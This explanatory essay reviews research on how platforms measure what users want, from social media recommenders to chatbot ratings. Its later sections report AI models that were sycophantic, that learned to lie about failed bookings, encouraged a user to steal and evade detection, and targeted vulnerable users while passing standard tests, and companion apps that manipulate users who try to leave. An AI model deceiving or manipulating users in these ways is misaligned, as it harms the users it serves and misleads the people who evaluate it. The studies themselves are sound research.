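In the summer of 2022, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested whether unpleasant posts keep people on a site (*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025). They had 742 people install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid rude and disrespectful posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group, who weren't told when this started. It removed 7% of what they would otherwise have seen.

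People spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9.2%, and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on related sites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit.

If we treat time spent as a sign of preference, these people were worse off without the toxic posts. But someone can dislike an insult and still open the comments to see how others reacted. The researchers tested this by showing posts to another 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing extra for doing so.

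The researchers then asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts in a later task. A higher figure suggests that the posts are more unpleasant to read. People seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a similar neutral one, though the evidence was weak. They wanted about the same for a post with swearing but no hatred as for a cleaner version, and they found the post with swearing more entertaining. So toxic posts attracted more clicks, but the study found no sign that people valued reading them more. The result about welfare no longer appears in the abstract that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised in May 2026, so it is best to treat it as tentative.

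In a theoretical paper, *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (2024), three of the researchers (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski) had also shown that a platform funded by advertising can profit from posts that harm users if those posts keep them on the site. A subscription service has less reason to show such posts, because they reduce what people will pay.

Toxic posts don't increase engagement everywhere. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, ran two trials of 100,000 users each on Nextdoor, where neighbours talk under their real names. The second trial cut views of offensive posts by 95%, with no significant effect on how often people visited, how much they read or how much they posted. There may have been too little offensive content for its removal to matter. In the first trial, people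 saw an average of more than 300 comments a month, about two of which had been reported as hurtful or harmful.

### Some people were worse off without them

Two members of the Facebook team later worked on a similar experiment that measured mental health. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, followed 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit and hid toxic posts from some of them for six weeks. In that group, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations and loneliness by 0.34. Hiding a similar number of harmless posts at random had no effect on mental health, so seeing fewer posts doesn't by itself explain the result.

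The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and fewer from big accounts. The researchers think the filter cut people off from what friends and political allies were arguing about. For example, a friend's angry post about her landlord may count as toxic, but it also tells people what is happening in her life.

This is a surprising result from a fairly small sample, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being from their five alternative rankings. If the result is right, though, it makes the simplest interpretation of the earlier experiment more plausible, which is that people used Facebook less without the toxic posts because it had become less useful to them. The two experiments involved different people and partly different platforms, so the same thing may not have happened in both.

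### Which sessions do people regret?

People can also want to see each post and still wish they had put the phone down earlier. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, studied this with 17 Android users for a week. An app asked them why they had opened other apps, then took a screenshot every five seconds. Each evening, the participants reviewed the screenshots from each session and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they regretted it.

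Researchers used a language model to sort 34,313 screenshots from social media apps, covering about 50 hours, by what the person was doing. On a test set, the model's labels matched those of human judges 79% of the time. People most regretted sessions spent mainly viewing recommended content or reading comments. They felt somewhat less regret about viewing posts from accounts they followed, and the least about searching and messaging.

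People regretted sessions most when they had opened the app with no specific goal. When they opened it to message someone, the session turned into something else more than 60% of the time, and people regretted these sessions slightly more.

Recommended content may not have caused all of the regret. One participant said she was less likely to regret using Facebook as a deliberate break than using it to avoid other tasks. If people turn to recommended videos mainly to put off work, they may regret the delay and blame the videos. Recommended content was still linked to regret after the researchers controlled for people's intentions and session length, but other differences between sessions could have contributed to the link.

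Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, asked 21 people, mostly undergraduates, about 1,445 sessions soon after each one ended. Regret had a correlation of only 0.20 with session length, which accounted for about 4% of the variation in regret, and 0.48 with having stayed longer than intended, which accounted for about 23%. A platform can therefore infer very little about regret from session length alone. Regret was also somewhat higher late at night, even after adjusting for session length.

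The average regret score was 3.46, slightly below the middle of the scale, so the typical session was not one that people strongly regretted.

The researchers also tried to predict which sessions people would regret more than they usually did, using only information from before the session, such as the day of the week and the previous day's screen time. Given one such session and one other session from the same person, their best model would pick the right one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding data from a smartwatch barely helped.

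These studies had 17 and 21 participants, so they can suggest what regret depends on but are too small to show how much of their social media use people in general regret. The thousands of screenshots and sessions don't fix this, because they all come from the same few people.

### Do people say what they really want?

Someone who loves political fights may tell a researcher that she wants civil debate because that sounds better. In the Twitter audit, the same people rated both feeds, so a habit of giving low ratings would affect both equally. But the algorithm's feed contained more angry political tweets, and if people were embarrassed to admit liking them, the algorithm would have looked worse than it was. This objection therefore applies most strongly to the finding that people disliked the algorithm's political selection.

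Embarrassment probably doesn't explain all of it. People mostly turned down attacks on their own side, and the feeds built from their answers contained about as much hostility towards the other side as the algorithm's did. If they had only wanted to seem respectable, they would have turned down those hostile tweets too, so their answers seem sincere.

The slight overall preference for the algorithm's feed is more reliable, since embarrassment about liking angry tweets would have made it look smaller. The finding that the algorithm selected angrier and more hostile tweets doesn't depend on what people said they wanted. Milli and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets, and its answers showed the same overall pattern as the readers'.

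The regret studies are easier to doubt. Many people believe scrolling is a waste of time and talking to friends is worthwhile, and the participants' answers closely match those beliefs. The link between regret and staying too long also relies on two answers from the same short survey. Someone who feels bad about a session may decide only afterwards that she had meant to leave sooner.

People's behavior supports part of the regret findings. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people set time limits on their apps and turned down money to keep those limits, so at least some use must be unwanted. The experiment doesn't show whether the unwanted use is mainly of recommended content.

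People can also be sincerely wrong about what is good for them. In the mental health experiment, participants whose toxic posts were filtered out became lonelier, but they were no more likely than the others to report a change in their experience of social media. Asking them whether they wanted the toxic posts back would probably not have revealed the problem.

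## Can platforms measure what users want in a better way?

People's survey answers can be mistaken, but they contain information that clicks and watch time leave out. A platform can't ask about every video, so YouTube asks some viewers about some videos and estimates what everyone else would have said.

### Predicting survey answers

YouTube asks viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and asks them to explain a high or very low rating. It counts the time they spent on the video as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five stars.

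Suppose the woman with the dripping tap had rated everything she watched. She gave the tutorial five stars and the man complaining about plumbers one. The three videos after the tutorial, which lasted nine, eight and eight minutes, got four, three and two stars. Her watch time was 29 minutes and 20 seconds, but her valued watch time would be only 13 minutes, with four from the tutorial and nine from the flooded-house video.

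Most viewings get no rating, so YouTube has trained a model on the ratings it does get to predict how everyone else would respond. A platform could then multiply the minutes it expects someone to watch by the predicted chance of a high rating. If the tutorial has a 90% chance and one of the eight-minute videos has a 40% chance, they score 3.6 and 3.2 minutes, so the tutorial comes first despite being half as long. This also helps with deciding how many minutes a like is worth, because a like now matters only as far as it predicts a high rating. However, minutes still count, so a 40-minute video with a 50% chance of a high rating would score 20 and rank above both.

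Low survey response rates leave platforms with few ratings for some videos and none from some users. If 200 people watch a video and 1% of them answer the survey, the platform has two ratings, so the model has to rely on viewers' behaviour and ratings of other videos. For someone who never answers surveys, predicted satisfaction is based mostly on behaviour. If he falls asleep during a train documentary and it plays to the end, the model may predict that he would rate such documentaries highly, because people who watch to the end usually give five stars.

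The people who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people watch a video and 600 of them would give it a high rating. If 5% of these 600 answer the survey, and 10% of the other 400 do, the platform gets 30 high ratings and 40 lower ones. Only 43% of the responses are high ratings, although 60% of viewers would have given one. This would matter less if the error were the same for every video, because the better-liked videos would still rank higher. But one presenter's fans may be keen to fill in surveys, while people who have just learned how to fix a tap may leave to do the repair without answering.

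A platform can correct for some differences in who answers its surveys. If heavy users answer three times as often as light users, it can give each heavy user's answer a third of the weight. This doesn't work when the decision to answer depends on the opinion itself, because the platform doesn't know what viewers who didn't answer thought. Testing a model trained on survey answers with answers held out from training wouldn't reveal the problem, since those answers also come from people who respond to surveys.

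YouTube's *Recommendations* lists surveys as one of several kinds of feedback. The company doesn't publish how much weight it gives each kind, so outsiders can't tell how much the surveys change what people see.

### Inferring value from several signals

A platform's logs may already contain something like a survey answer. Twitter let users press "See less often" on a tweet, and *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) used this button to estimate what other reactions indicate about value.

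In their model, a user either values a tweet or doesn't, and the platform never observes which. The researchers use the "See less often" button as an anchor, a signal whose connection to value they fix by assumption. They assume that users never press it on a tweet they value. The platform can then learn how a like or a reply relates to value from how often it occurs together with the anchor.

The researchers applied this to notifications that recommend tweets. In a simplified version with invented numbers, Twitter's algorithm picks 1,000 notifications, and we assume users value half of them. Users click on 200 of the recommended tweets. Of those, they like 100 and press "See less often" on 24, including three they also liked.

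The platform needs to know how many of the 200 clicks were on tweets that users didn't value. It can estimate this from an earlier test in which it sent notifications at random. Suppose users clicked on 16% of those notifications, and assume that they valued none of the tweets. The 500 unvalued notifications should then have produced 80 clicks, so the other 120 clicks were on valued tweets. A clicked tweet therefore has a 60% chance of being one the user valued.

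The platform can now use the anchor to estimate how likely users are to value a tweet they like. Users pressed "See less often" on 24 of the 80 unvalued tweets they clicked on, or 30%. If this rate is the same for unvalued tweets that people liked, the three presses among the 100 liked tweets imply that about ten of those tweets were unvalued. A liked tweet therefore has about a 90% chance of being valued, a figure calculated from the presses rather than chosen directly.

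The calculation depends on knowing that people often click on a tweet before deciding that they want to see less like it. Suppose the platform ignored this. If users pressed the button on 50 of the 500 unvalued notifications overall, it would assume a rate of 10% everywhere. The 24 presses after a click would then imply 240 unvalued tweets among only 200 clicks. The researchers' simplest model produced impossible results of this kind for almost every reaction. Once they allowed for people clicking before they judge, three days of data from Twitter gave these estimates:

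| Reaction to a notification or its tweet | Estimated chance that the user valued it |
|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 65% |
| Watched the video | 77% |
| Clicked on a link | 84% |
| Replied | 93% |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 95% |

The model can also learn what combinations of reactions mean. When someone opened a notification from their phone's home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the estimated chance of value was 91%. It was only 64% when someone already in the app clicked on a notification and stayed for a long time, since they might have stayed anyway. A formula that gives time in the app one fixed weight can't make this distinction. The platform can also refit the model when behaviour changes, for example after autoplay makes watching a video less informative.

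The 93% for replies shows how the method can fail. The researchers mention that people reply to tweets that make them angry. Someone who enjoys an argument, or can't resist one, has little reason to press "See less often", so the model counts the angry reply as a sign of value. It can learn only about dissatisfaction that makes people press the button. The button's wording is also a problem, because a person might value a friend's tweets and still want fewer of them.

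Other assumptions are also doubtful. Users presumably valued some of the random notifications. If they valued 20% of these in our example, the estimate for a click would rise from 60% to 67%. And if Twitter had trained its algorithm to get clicks, its picks might attract more clicks for reasons unrelated to value.

Milli, Belli and Hardt suggested comparing the estimates with survey answers, and checking whether more users complain or quit when a platform ranks by the estimates. They evaluated only whether the relationships between reactions looked sensible. Their method is therefore good for finding consistent weights once somebody has defined value, but they didn't show that users value what it selects.

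### Do people come back?

A platform can look at whether a session makes people return, instead of judging each item. In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Meta researchers Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues try to separate two reasons for returning. A session can leave someone wanting more for a few hours, or it can be useful or enjoyable enough to bring them back weeks later. The researchers attribute the short-lived effect to the impulsive System 1 and the lasting one to System 2.

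They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Earthquakes and their aftershocks are a common example. Each user has a base rate of visits, and every session adds to it. After t days, the extra visits per day from one session are:

a₁b₁ × e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂ × e^(−b₂t)

The session directly causes a₁ extra visits through impulse and a₂ through utility. These effects fade at rates b₁ and b₂, respectively, and the researchers assume that b₁ is larger.

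Suppose b₁ is 2 and b₂ is 0.1, so the impulse is almost gone after two days, while the effect of utility takes about a week to halve. Suppose also that a₁ is 0.5 and a₂ is 0.1 for an evening of pranks, and that a₁ is 0.1 and a₂ is 0.4 for an evening of chess lessons.

| Expected extra visits | After pranks | After chess lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Within a day | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Later | 0.16 | 0.38 |
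| Total | 0.60 | 0.50 |

A platform that measures next-day retention or counts every return would choose the pranks, while one that estimates a₂ separately would choose the chess lessons. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the timing of past visits is enough to separate the two effects, provided people behave as the model assumes. In their simulations, recommending by estimated utility made users much better off than recommending by engagement, but they haven't tested this on real people.

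### Pinterest looks for early signs of return

Pinterest, where people save and organise images called Pins, takes a more practical approach. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour within a session that predicts later visits. It would take weeks to see whether each recommendation brought someone back, and even then the platform couldn't be sure which one was responsible.

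The researchers studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% then became regular users, meaning they were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving Pins and exploring several subjects in depth predicted this change. People who glanced at many subjects were less likely to become regular users, once the researchers allowed for how many Pins each person had seen. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, the model would pick the right one only 65 to 70% of the time.

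The team turned these findings into rewards for the ranking system. One reward credits a Pin for what the user does later in the session. Suppose a woman taps on a picture of a bathroom shelf, saves the next Pin she sees, and downloads another one three steps later. If each action is worth 1 and credit shrinks by a fifth at every step, the shelf Pin's credit is 1 + 0.8³, or about 1.5. Another reward favours Pins unlike anything in the user's established interests, which might eventually help someone like Maya find chess.

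In an A/B test, giving credit for later downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36%. Time in the app and the number of weekly users each rose by 0.10%. These effects are small, but 0.1% of a large platform's users is a lot of people.

The researchers also added a penalty for Pins that people open and close within a second. At first, overall home feed figures improved, but less active users engaged less and returned less often. The team found that a very short look meant something different for these users, and cut their threshold to half a second. In a month-long test of the new version, daily and weekly users increased in both groups, people hid or reported fewer Pins, and time in the app rose by 0.35%.

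The Pinterest test partly resembles one by Zou and colleagues, who changed a video platform's model so that it no longer counted abandoned clicks as successes. Retention rose in both tests, but time spent mostly fell on the video platform and rose on Pinterest. Better recommendations can apparently raise or lower time spent, which is a good reason not to use it as the goal.

Wang and colleagues still treat longer sessions as a sign of success. They argue that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, which lead to quicker returns and so to retention. People whose sessions lasted over 20 minutes typically came back 2.7 hours sooner than others, but the researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Someone who loves redecorating would stay longer and come back sooner even if neither caused the other. The pattern also fits Carla, who stays too long every night and comes back the next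 evening.

### Habit brings people back too

If people open a video app every evening out of habit, their high return rate doesn't show that they value what they watch.

The System-2 model partly accounts for habit. If Ben opens the app whenever he sits on the sofa, no matter what it showed him the night before, his visits belong to his base rate and no video gets credit for them. The model has a problem when some videos build a habit faster than others. The payments experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that habits can last for weeks, and the model would count such a lasting effect as utility. Agarwal and colleagues say they leave out long-term addiction, in which people keep coming back whatever their experience on the platform.

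A longer A/B test wouldn't necessarily help, because it would also give the habit more time to grow. A platform could learn more by removing a cue. Suppose it turns off notifications for a random group of users and finds that people who watch chess lessons visit as often as before, while those who watch pranks visit much less. This would suggest that the visits to watch pranks had depended more on notifications. However, a platform can't run this test on cues outside its control, such as Ben's sofa.

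Retention also misses the benefit to users who got what they needed and have no reason to return. The woman with the tap may not open the app for a month because the tutorial worked. But students who wish TikTok didn't exist still come back because their friends are there.

Return visits are better evidence of what users want than session length. When Bing accidentally showed people bad results, they immediately ran more queries, but Kohavi and colleagues expected them to come back less often over time. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people eventually quit a feed that is too hard to stop scrolling. Low retention can therefore be a sign that people would rather be elsewhere, but high retention doesn't show that those who return are getting the feed they would choose.

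### Letting users decide

A platform can also let people choose what they see. YouTube lets viewers remove recommendations, pick topics, and delete or pause their watch history. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes a system that people can steer with plain-language requests, such as "more chess and fewer arguments".

It is less clear how well such controls work. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) noted that little was known about the effect of YouTube's "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" buttons, or whether users were aware of them. EU officials say TikTok's equivalent button stops working after a while.

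People are also poor judges of whether a control is working. In their 2022 review of recommender systems, Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing made users more satisfied, and other studies in which users failed to notice large effects from controls that did work. A platform therefore can't tell whether a control works just by asking people if they feel in control. The review lists designing controls that people will use as an open problem.

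Governments are trying to make sure users notice one such choice. In September 2026 the Australian government published a draft law that would require platforms to send every user a notification offering a choice of default feed, with or without personalised recommendations (Prime Minister of Australia, *My feed, My Way*, 2026). The choice is for people over 16, according to AsiaOne's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026), because Australia already has a minimum age for social media. Companies could be fined up to A$109 million.

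Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, reports that most experts would have preferred to make the feed without recommendations the default. The default matters because many people will dismiss the notification without reading it. Even people who read it may not want to switch. Lisa Harrison, a communications lecturer quoted in eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), cites a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, in which one in five said they would turn personalised recommendations off. Harrison thinks those who do switch will find their feed "feels quieter than the one they left".

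The one-in-five figure reflects what people say they would do, but it is close to the 24% of X users in the study by Gauthier and colleagues who were using the chronological feed although the ranked one was the default. A platform could reasonably cite both figures as evidence that most people want recommendations, but neither shows that people want recommendations chosen by predicted engagement. Someone who would like a feed based on her own survey answers can't choose it if the notification offers only the existing algorithm or none. The opt-out rate would therefore depend on which options the notification offers.

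### Choosing a mode before watching

The choice between all recommendations and none is too crude for many people. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 606 American YouTube users, 40% of whom were trying to take more control of how they spent their time there. Of the changes people wanted to make, 37% were about spending less time. Another 51% were about what they watched, such as more educational videos or fewer meaningless ones, and a time limit doesn't help with those changes.

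The researchers built an app with two modes for watching YouTube videos. Explore opened with recommendations, showed related videos and played the next one automatically. Focus opened with a search bar and had no autoplay or related videos. Forty-six people who wanted to change their habits used the app for three weeks. They spent one week in each mode and could switch between the two in the final week.

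Nearly everyone switched, typically eight or nine times during that week. Some searched in Focus for a particular video and changed to Explore after watching it, which let them look around without facing a page of temptations first. Participants rated each version from 1 to 7 after using it:

| | Explore | Focus | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
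| Support for personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Minutes per week | 117 | 145 | 107 |

People preferred Focus to Explore and spent more time in it, although they started fewer videos there. A platform that compared only time spent would also have chosen Focus over Explore, but it would have ranked the version with the switch last, even though users rated it highest.

The test put recommendations at a disadvantage. YouTube doesn't share people's personal recommendations with outside apps, so Explore showed generally popular videos instead. It also added the word "viral" to every search to make the results more distracting. The week with the switch always came last, so people may have liked that version partly because they had got used to the app. The researchers also don't know how much time participants spent on YouTube itself.

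Surprisingly, even this weak commitment helped, though anyone in Focus could get the recommendations back with one tap. Lukoff and colleagues suggest that it works because avoiding the sight of a temptation is easier than resisting it. The time limits that Allcott and colleagues offered were a real obstacle, and would probably suit Carla better at 11 p.m.

A switch between modes such as Focus and Explore can also produce better data. If someone chooses Focus and searches for how to mend a flat tyre, a short session probably means success. If they choose Explore on a Sunday afternoon, a long session is a better sign. The log now includes what they said they wanted before any videos could distract them.

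### Software that chooses for you

A user could instead have an agent, a program that acts on her behalf, compare what several platforms offer. Because the agent wouldn't belong to a video platform, its developer would have less reason to optimize it for watch time. But platforms could make their items sound better than they are, a problem that Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) model in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*.

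Suppose one platform describes a video worth 0.5 to Maya as worth 0.9, and another accurately describes its video as worth 0.7. Her agent picks the first, she watches it, and the agent learns that the description was 0.4 too high. If the agent subtracts 0.4 from that platform's next claim of 0.9, it will pick the honest platform. Without this correction, every platform can claim the maximum without penalty, and the agent may as well choose at random.

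The agent learns only about platforms whose videos Maya tries, so a large market can make her worse off at first. Suppose her usual platform offers videos worth 0.6, one rival offers videos worth 1, and 18 others offer videos worth nothing, but all 20 claim to be perfect. Over her first ten choices, she would get an average of at most 0.16 per choice, compared with 0.6 if she had stayed with her usual platform. In the researchers' simulations, agents that tracked credibility eventually did better than the original platform in an artificial market, but still did worse than it in a market based on Amazon data.

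The model also assumes that the agent learns exactly how much each item was worth to the user after she has consumed it. YouTube has been trying to measure that value with star ratings and surveys. If the agent relied on Maya's watch time, it would repeat the platform's mistakes. Asking her about every video would soon annoy her.

Platforms may also refuse to cooperate. Gamba and colleagues compare agents with ad blockers, which depend on what a web browser lets them do. In 2019 Google announced rules that limited how Chrome extensions could filter web pages, citing security and performance. The rules didn't ban ad blockers, but many became less capable. Firefox kept the older system, so people who wanted a fully capable ad blocker could switch browsers. An agent that reorders someone's feed would similarly depend on the platform for access to the posts.

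### Are preferences enough?

All these methods try to find out which option a person prefers. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a list of preferences can't adequately describe what people care about, because it leaves out their reasons. If a woman puts her career ahead of her relationships, the list looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure from others. Economists can exclude choices driven by addiction, but they have to decide what counts as an addiction, and they can't determine that from the preferences alone.

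Some researchers propose "thick models of value", which would represent what people care about and why, and would separate lasting values from impulses and fads. Suppose Maya watches chess lessons because she wants to play well enough to enjoy a game with her grandfather. A platform that recorded only that she prefers chess to football might keep offering her famous games. If it also recorded her reason, it could offer two lessons on the openings he likes and then suggest that she call him.

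The second platform would probably serve her better. But a recommender has to rank thousands of videos within a fraction of a second, so someone has to turn Maya's reason into a number that the system can predict for each video. Once the platform ranks by that number, Goodhart's law applies to it as well. Stray and colleagues argue in their review that anyone who tells social media companies not to optimise for engagement has to say what to optimise for instead. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples.

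Someone also has to decide which reasons count. Edelman and his co-authors don't want to impose one idea of a good life, and they compare their approach to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but leaves people free to choose what to say. But a rule that treats friendship as a value and celebrity gossip as a passing taste will sometimes be wrong about a person, such as someone who talks about that gossip with her sister every Sunday.

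A thick description could still improve platforms' existing measurements. If Maya has told the platform why she watches chess, it can ask her after a month whether she is playing better, instead of how many stars she would give the last video. It could then use answers like hers as the anchor for interpreting other people's clicks, saves and return visits. The platform would have to decide in advance to count it as a success if she stops watching because she has reached her goal.

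## Do ratings and time spent mislead the developers of AI chatbots in the same way?

People tell a chatbot what they want. If a woman with a dripping tap asks which washer to buy, the log contains her request in her own words, so the developer doesn't have to infer it from clicks on thumbnails. She can also rate the reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

The developer learns much less from the length of the conversation. She may send two messages to a chatbot that names the right washer immediately and nine to one that misunderstands her tap. Bing likewise got more queries when its results were bad. But someone who talks to a chatbot for company may send 90 messages and be glad of all of them.

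OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests a new version of ChatGPT on a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies shown side by side, and their patterns of use. Platforms run similar A/B tests on their feeds. But chatbot developers can also use ratings to train the model itself.

### How a rating becomes a reward

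Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, then on examples of good replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, each reply gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and gives them different weights. Nobody can rate every reply written during training, so developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which replies people would prefer.

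Suppose a man asks a chatbot for comments on his plan to leave his job and sell candles. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and has a 90% chance. If a thumbs-up has a weight of 0.2, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.90 to 0.78. If the weight is 0.6, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.14 to 1.10.

Someone has to choose this weight, just as someone chooses the weights at X, but X's weights only reorder posts other people have written. Training on ratings changes how the model writes, so the man's thumbs-up can affect the advice strangers get about their own plans.

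### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

The updated model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that sycophantic models may "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" to win approval without giving better answers.

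OpenAI's standard tests had generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its tests before launch specifically measured it. It therefore had to weigh a few testers' impressions against favorable user data, and it chose to rely on the data.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users soon complained that the model was obsequious. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said that around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and it blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

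In a later, more specific account, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse. The company called this an early assessment and didn't report training a version without the ratings for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

The failure of the A/B test is better established. Users rated the model well, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. One plausible explanation is that people rate one reply at a time, and a compliment on a plan is pleasant. The praise may start to seem worthless only after the model has called every plan brilliant for a week, or has said the same about a friend's plan. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

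### Learning whom to manipulate

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on ratings could go much further. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play its users and score each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process.

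In one setting, users wanted to book things such as flights, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In another setting, users described temptations such as gambling and rewarded replies that encouraged them. One user, a pharmacist, was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her how to avoid being noticed.

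Most real people would presumably not reward bad advice, so the researchers reduced the share of users who did. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to encourage those users while giving sensible advice to the rest. It told the two groups apart using descriptions of their character, but it could also use an arbitrary clue. In one version, the users who rewarded bad advice liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to base its advice on the user's preferred colour.

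When users' profiles and opening messages didn't show whether they would reward bad advice, the model had to infer this from the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded bad advice and 20% with users who didn't.

A developer looking at averages could easily miss this. If bad advice raises the share of positive ratings from 40% to 90% among 2% of users, the overall share rises by one percentage point, which looks like a small improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect it either, because the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as it had before the training.

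Neither attempted remedy fully worked. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the model from encouraging harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the model trained on the remaining data stopped making false claims about bookings but talked more users out of booking.

These users were programs, and the researchers had instructed some of them to reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn through training to identify such people if they exist, but not how common they are. The researchers admit that parts of the set-up were unrealistic, such as the booking tool that always failed. They got similar results with larger models, though every model they tested was far weaker than the chatbots of 2026. They also cite a study from the same year in which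 training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

### How people rate risky conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had a version of Claude read the conversations and rate their "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

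Anthropic estimates that severe risk occurs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In typical examples, Claude confirmed that a user's relatives were spying on them, declared a partner "toxic", or wrote complete messages to an ex.

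The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average. A developer who trained a chatbot on these ratings alone could end up with more such conversations.

Ratings were below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. This finding is less informative than it sounds, because the researchers identified many of these cases by expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. The cases where people seemed to have adopted false beliefs are more worrying, because those people kept giving good ratings, and users can't warn a developer about mistakes they haven't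 noticed.

The high ratings don't prove that users were wrong about what was good for them. Some of the partners Claude called toxic may have been toxic. The people who rate conversations may also differ from other users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Users had mostly asked for what they got, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?"

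Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited bad replies, such as a request for a moral verdict, and had Claude answer each one 32 times. They then picked the reply that the preference model scored highest out of two, out of four, and so on. If it had favoured risky replies, their share would have risen as it had more replies to choose from. The share barely changed. So this preference model did not share the apparent bias of the raw ratings, but it did nothing to correct it either. (The prompts were artificial, and the program that judged the replies was sometimes inconsistent.)

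Anthropic says its models have become less sycophantic from one generation to the next. Yet among rated conversations, the share with at least a moderate risk rose over the year. The researchers can't tell whether the rise came from changes in the models, the people using them or the kinds of conversation people chose to rate.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot, and most make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertisements. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

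Researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some companions wrote that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt them by going, and others hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, never used such tactics.

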